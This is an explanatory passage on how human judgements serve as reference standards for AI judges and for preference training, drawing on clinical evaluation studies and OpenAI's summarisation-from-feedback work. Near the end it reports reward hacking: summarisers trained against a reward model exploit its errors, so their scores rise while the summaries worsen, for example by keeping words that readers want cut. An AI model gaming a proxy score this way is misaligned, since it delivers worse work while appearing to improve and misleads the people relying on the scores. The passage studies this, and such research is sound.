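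Even in a fair comparison, a judge can match a typical human rater and still fall well short of the best achievable score. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) distinguishes a typical rater's performance from that of an ideal model that always gives the true average opinion. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.49, one rater's scores should correlate at 0.62 with the average of four others, while the ideal model would reach 0.91 with the average of five.

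When human raters agree poorly with each other, the target for a model is even lower. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the students' average alpha with each other was 0.61 on the seven tasks where they agreed best, and all but the weakest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, the students' average was only 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. Matching such a low standard shows that a model is no worse than the students, but not that its answers are good enough to use.

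*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used a single clinician to check the AI judges' work, so it could not measure how much experts would have disagreed. The clinician found very few mistakes, but the tasks included extracting diagnoses from text, which probably leaves little room for opinion. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement between AI judges and experts in many settings, though agreement varied widely between tasks.

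If the reference standard is a person's opinion, a judge also cannot get credit for being better than that person. *Artificial Authority* describes a medical study that measured an AI judge's error as its distance from clinicians' scores. The researchers read the judge's explanations and found that it had caught some inaccuracies the clinicians missed, including drugs wrongly listed as asthma medication. A judge that lowered its score for such an inaccuracy would have increased its measured error, because its score would have been further from the clinicians'.

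### Local clinicians as the standard

In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) compared five AI judges with six clinicians from a district hospital in Rwanda on about 3,000 answers to questions from community health workers. Other clinicians wrote some of the answers, and language models wrote the rest. The hospital and the Rwanda Biomedical Centre chose the six clinicians to represent frontline clinical judgement in the country, so readers know whose standard the AI judges were supposed to meet.

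Two clinicians scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. If their scores differed by more than a point, they discussed the answer with a third clinician. The clinicians could not resolve 18 cases, which the researchers removed. Nobody recorded how the scores changed during discussion, so the study cannot show how far the final scores differed from the clinicians' independent opinions.

The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on four of the 11 criteria, and GPT-5 matched them on two. The best weighted "jury" of several judges matched them on five. A judge counted as matching if its average score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of the clinicians' average. This is a weak test of individual verdicts, because a judge could pass it by giving every answer roughly the average score. On individual answers, the average kappa was 0.22 between an AI judge and a clinician,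 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two AI judges.

The AI judges' higher agreement does not make them more accurate. Nearly all of them gave almost every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, while the clinicians saw some bias. The AI judges may have lacked the local knowledge to recognise it. They had received only general instructions and a few examples, and Williams and colleagues think Rwandan guidelines and more context might have narrowed the gap.

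The clinicians themselves tended to rate answers by other clinicians above those by language models, with the odds of a higher rating 2.65 times as great. The clinicians' answers may have suited local conditions better, or the panel may have recognised and favoured a familiar style. There is no way to tell which from the ratings, because they are the study's only measure of quality. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a judge might disagree with the panel because the judge is closer to the right answer. They argue that medicine needs a definition of correctness that does not depend on comparison with experts.

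More specific questions may help in the meantime. Williams and colleagues contrast their results with those from HealthBench, an OpenAI test for which physicians wrote separate yes-or-no criteria for each case, such as whether an answer gives the right dose. Its developers reported that GPT-4.1 matched human judges on all 34 criteria they examined. The two studies used different questions and models, so the wording of the criteria is only one possible reason for the difference.

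### Training on preferences

Human preferences can also shape a system directly. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a summariser at OpenAI in three steps:

1. Hired labellers compared pairs of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, and said which was better and how sure they were.
2. A "reward model" learned to predict their choices by giving each summary a score.
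3. The summariser learned, by trial and error, to write summaries with higher scores.

The finished dataset contains 64,832 comparisons. Most have an answer from only one labeller, because the researchers wanted to cover as many pairs as possible. On pairs judged by several people, the majority vote of three labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller.

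The researchers used their own judgement as the reference standard. They trained the labellers, gave them feedback, and kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. On one set of summaries, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. This shows that the labellers had learned the researchers' standard about as well as the researchers shared it, but it doesn't show whether Reddit readers would make the same choices.

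The instructions may also explain part of what Hu and colleagues later found in these data. The instructions listed matching the post's purpose and style among the qualities of a good summary, and both were among the strongest predictors of the labellers' choices. However, matching the source's purpose predicted choices just as strongly for news, where the instructions told labellers to give it less weight.

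The reward model uses the same idea as the Bradley–Terry model, but calculates the score r from the text instead of giving each system a fixed score. For each pair, training reduces

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_other), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If 70% of labellers prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(0.70 / 0.30), or about 0.85. This difference reflects what share of labellers preferred A, but not who they were or why. With the earlier mixture of half experts and half novices, A would lead by only 0.10. With 10% experts, B would lead by 0.47. Either way, the summariser is rewarded for writing in the style of the leading summary, even if that style suits only one group. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) makes a similar objection to current methods of training on human preferences.

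Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on preferences to the human-written references 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Length accounted for some, but not most, of the advantage of the models trained on preferences.

The reward model was also nearly as good as a person at predicting labellers' choices. On news summaries it agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, while labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. But training a summariser to maximise the predicted score also rewards it for exploiting the reward model's mistakes. When Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisers harder and harder against an earlier version of the reward model, people preferred the summaries more often at first and then less often, even as the predicted scores kept rising, until higher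 scores went with worse summaries.

One of the mistakes was to undervalue shorter summaries. When labellers' edits meant to improve a summary also made it shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. A summariser trained on that model could therefore score higher by keeping words that most readers would want removed.
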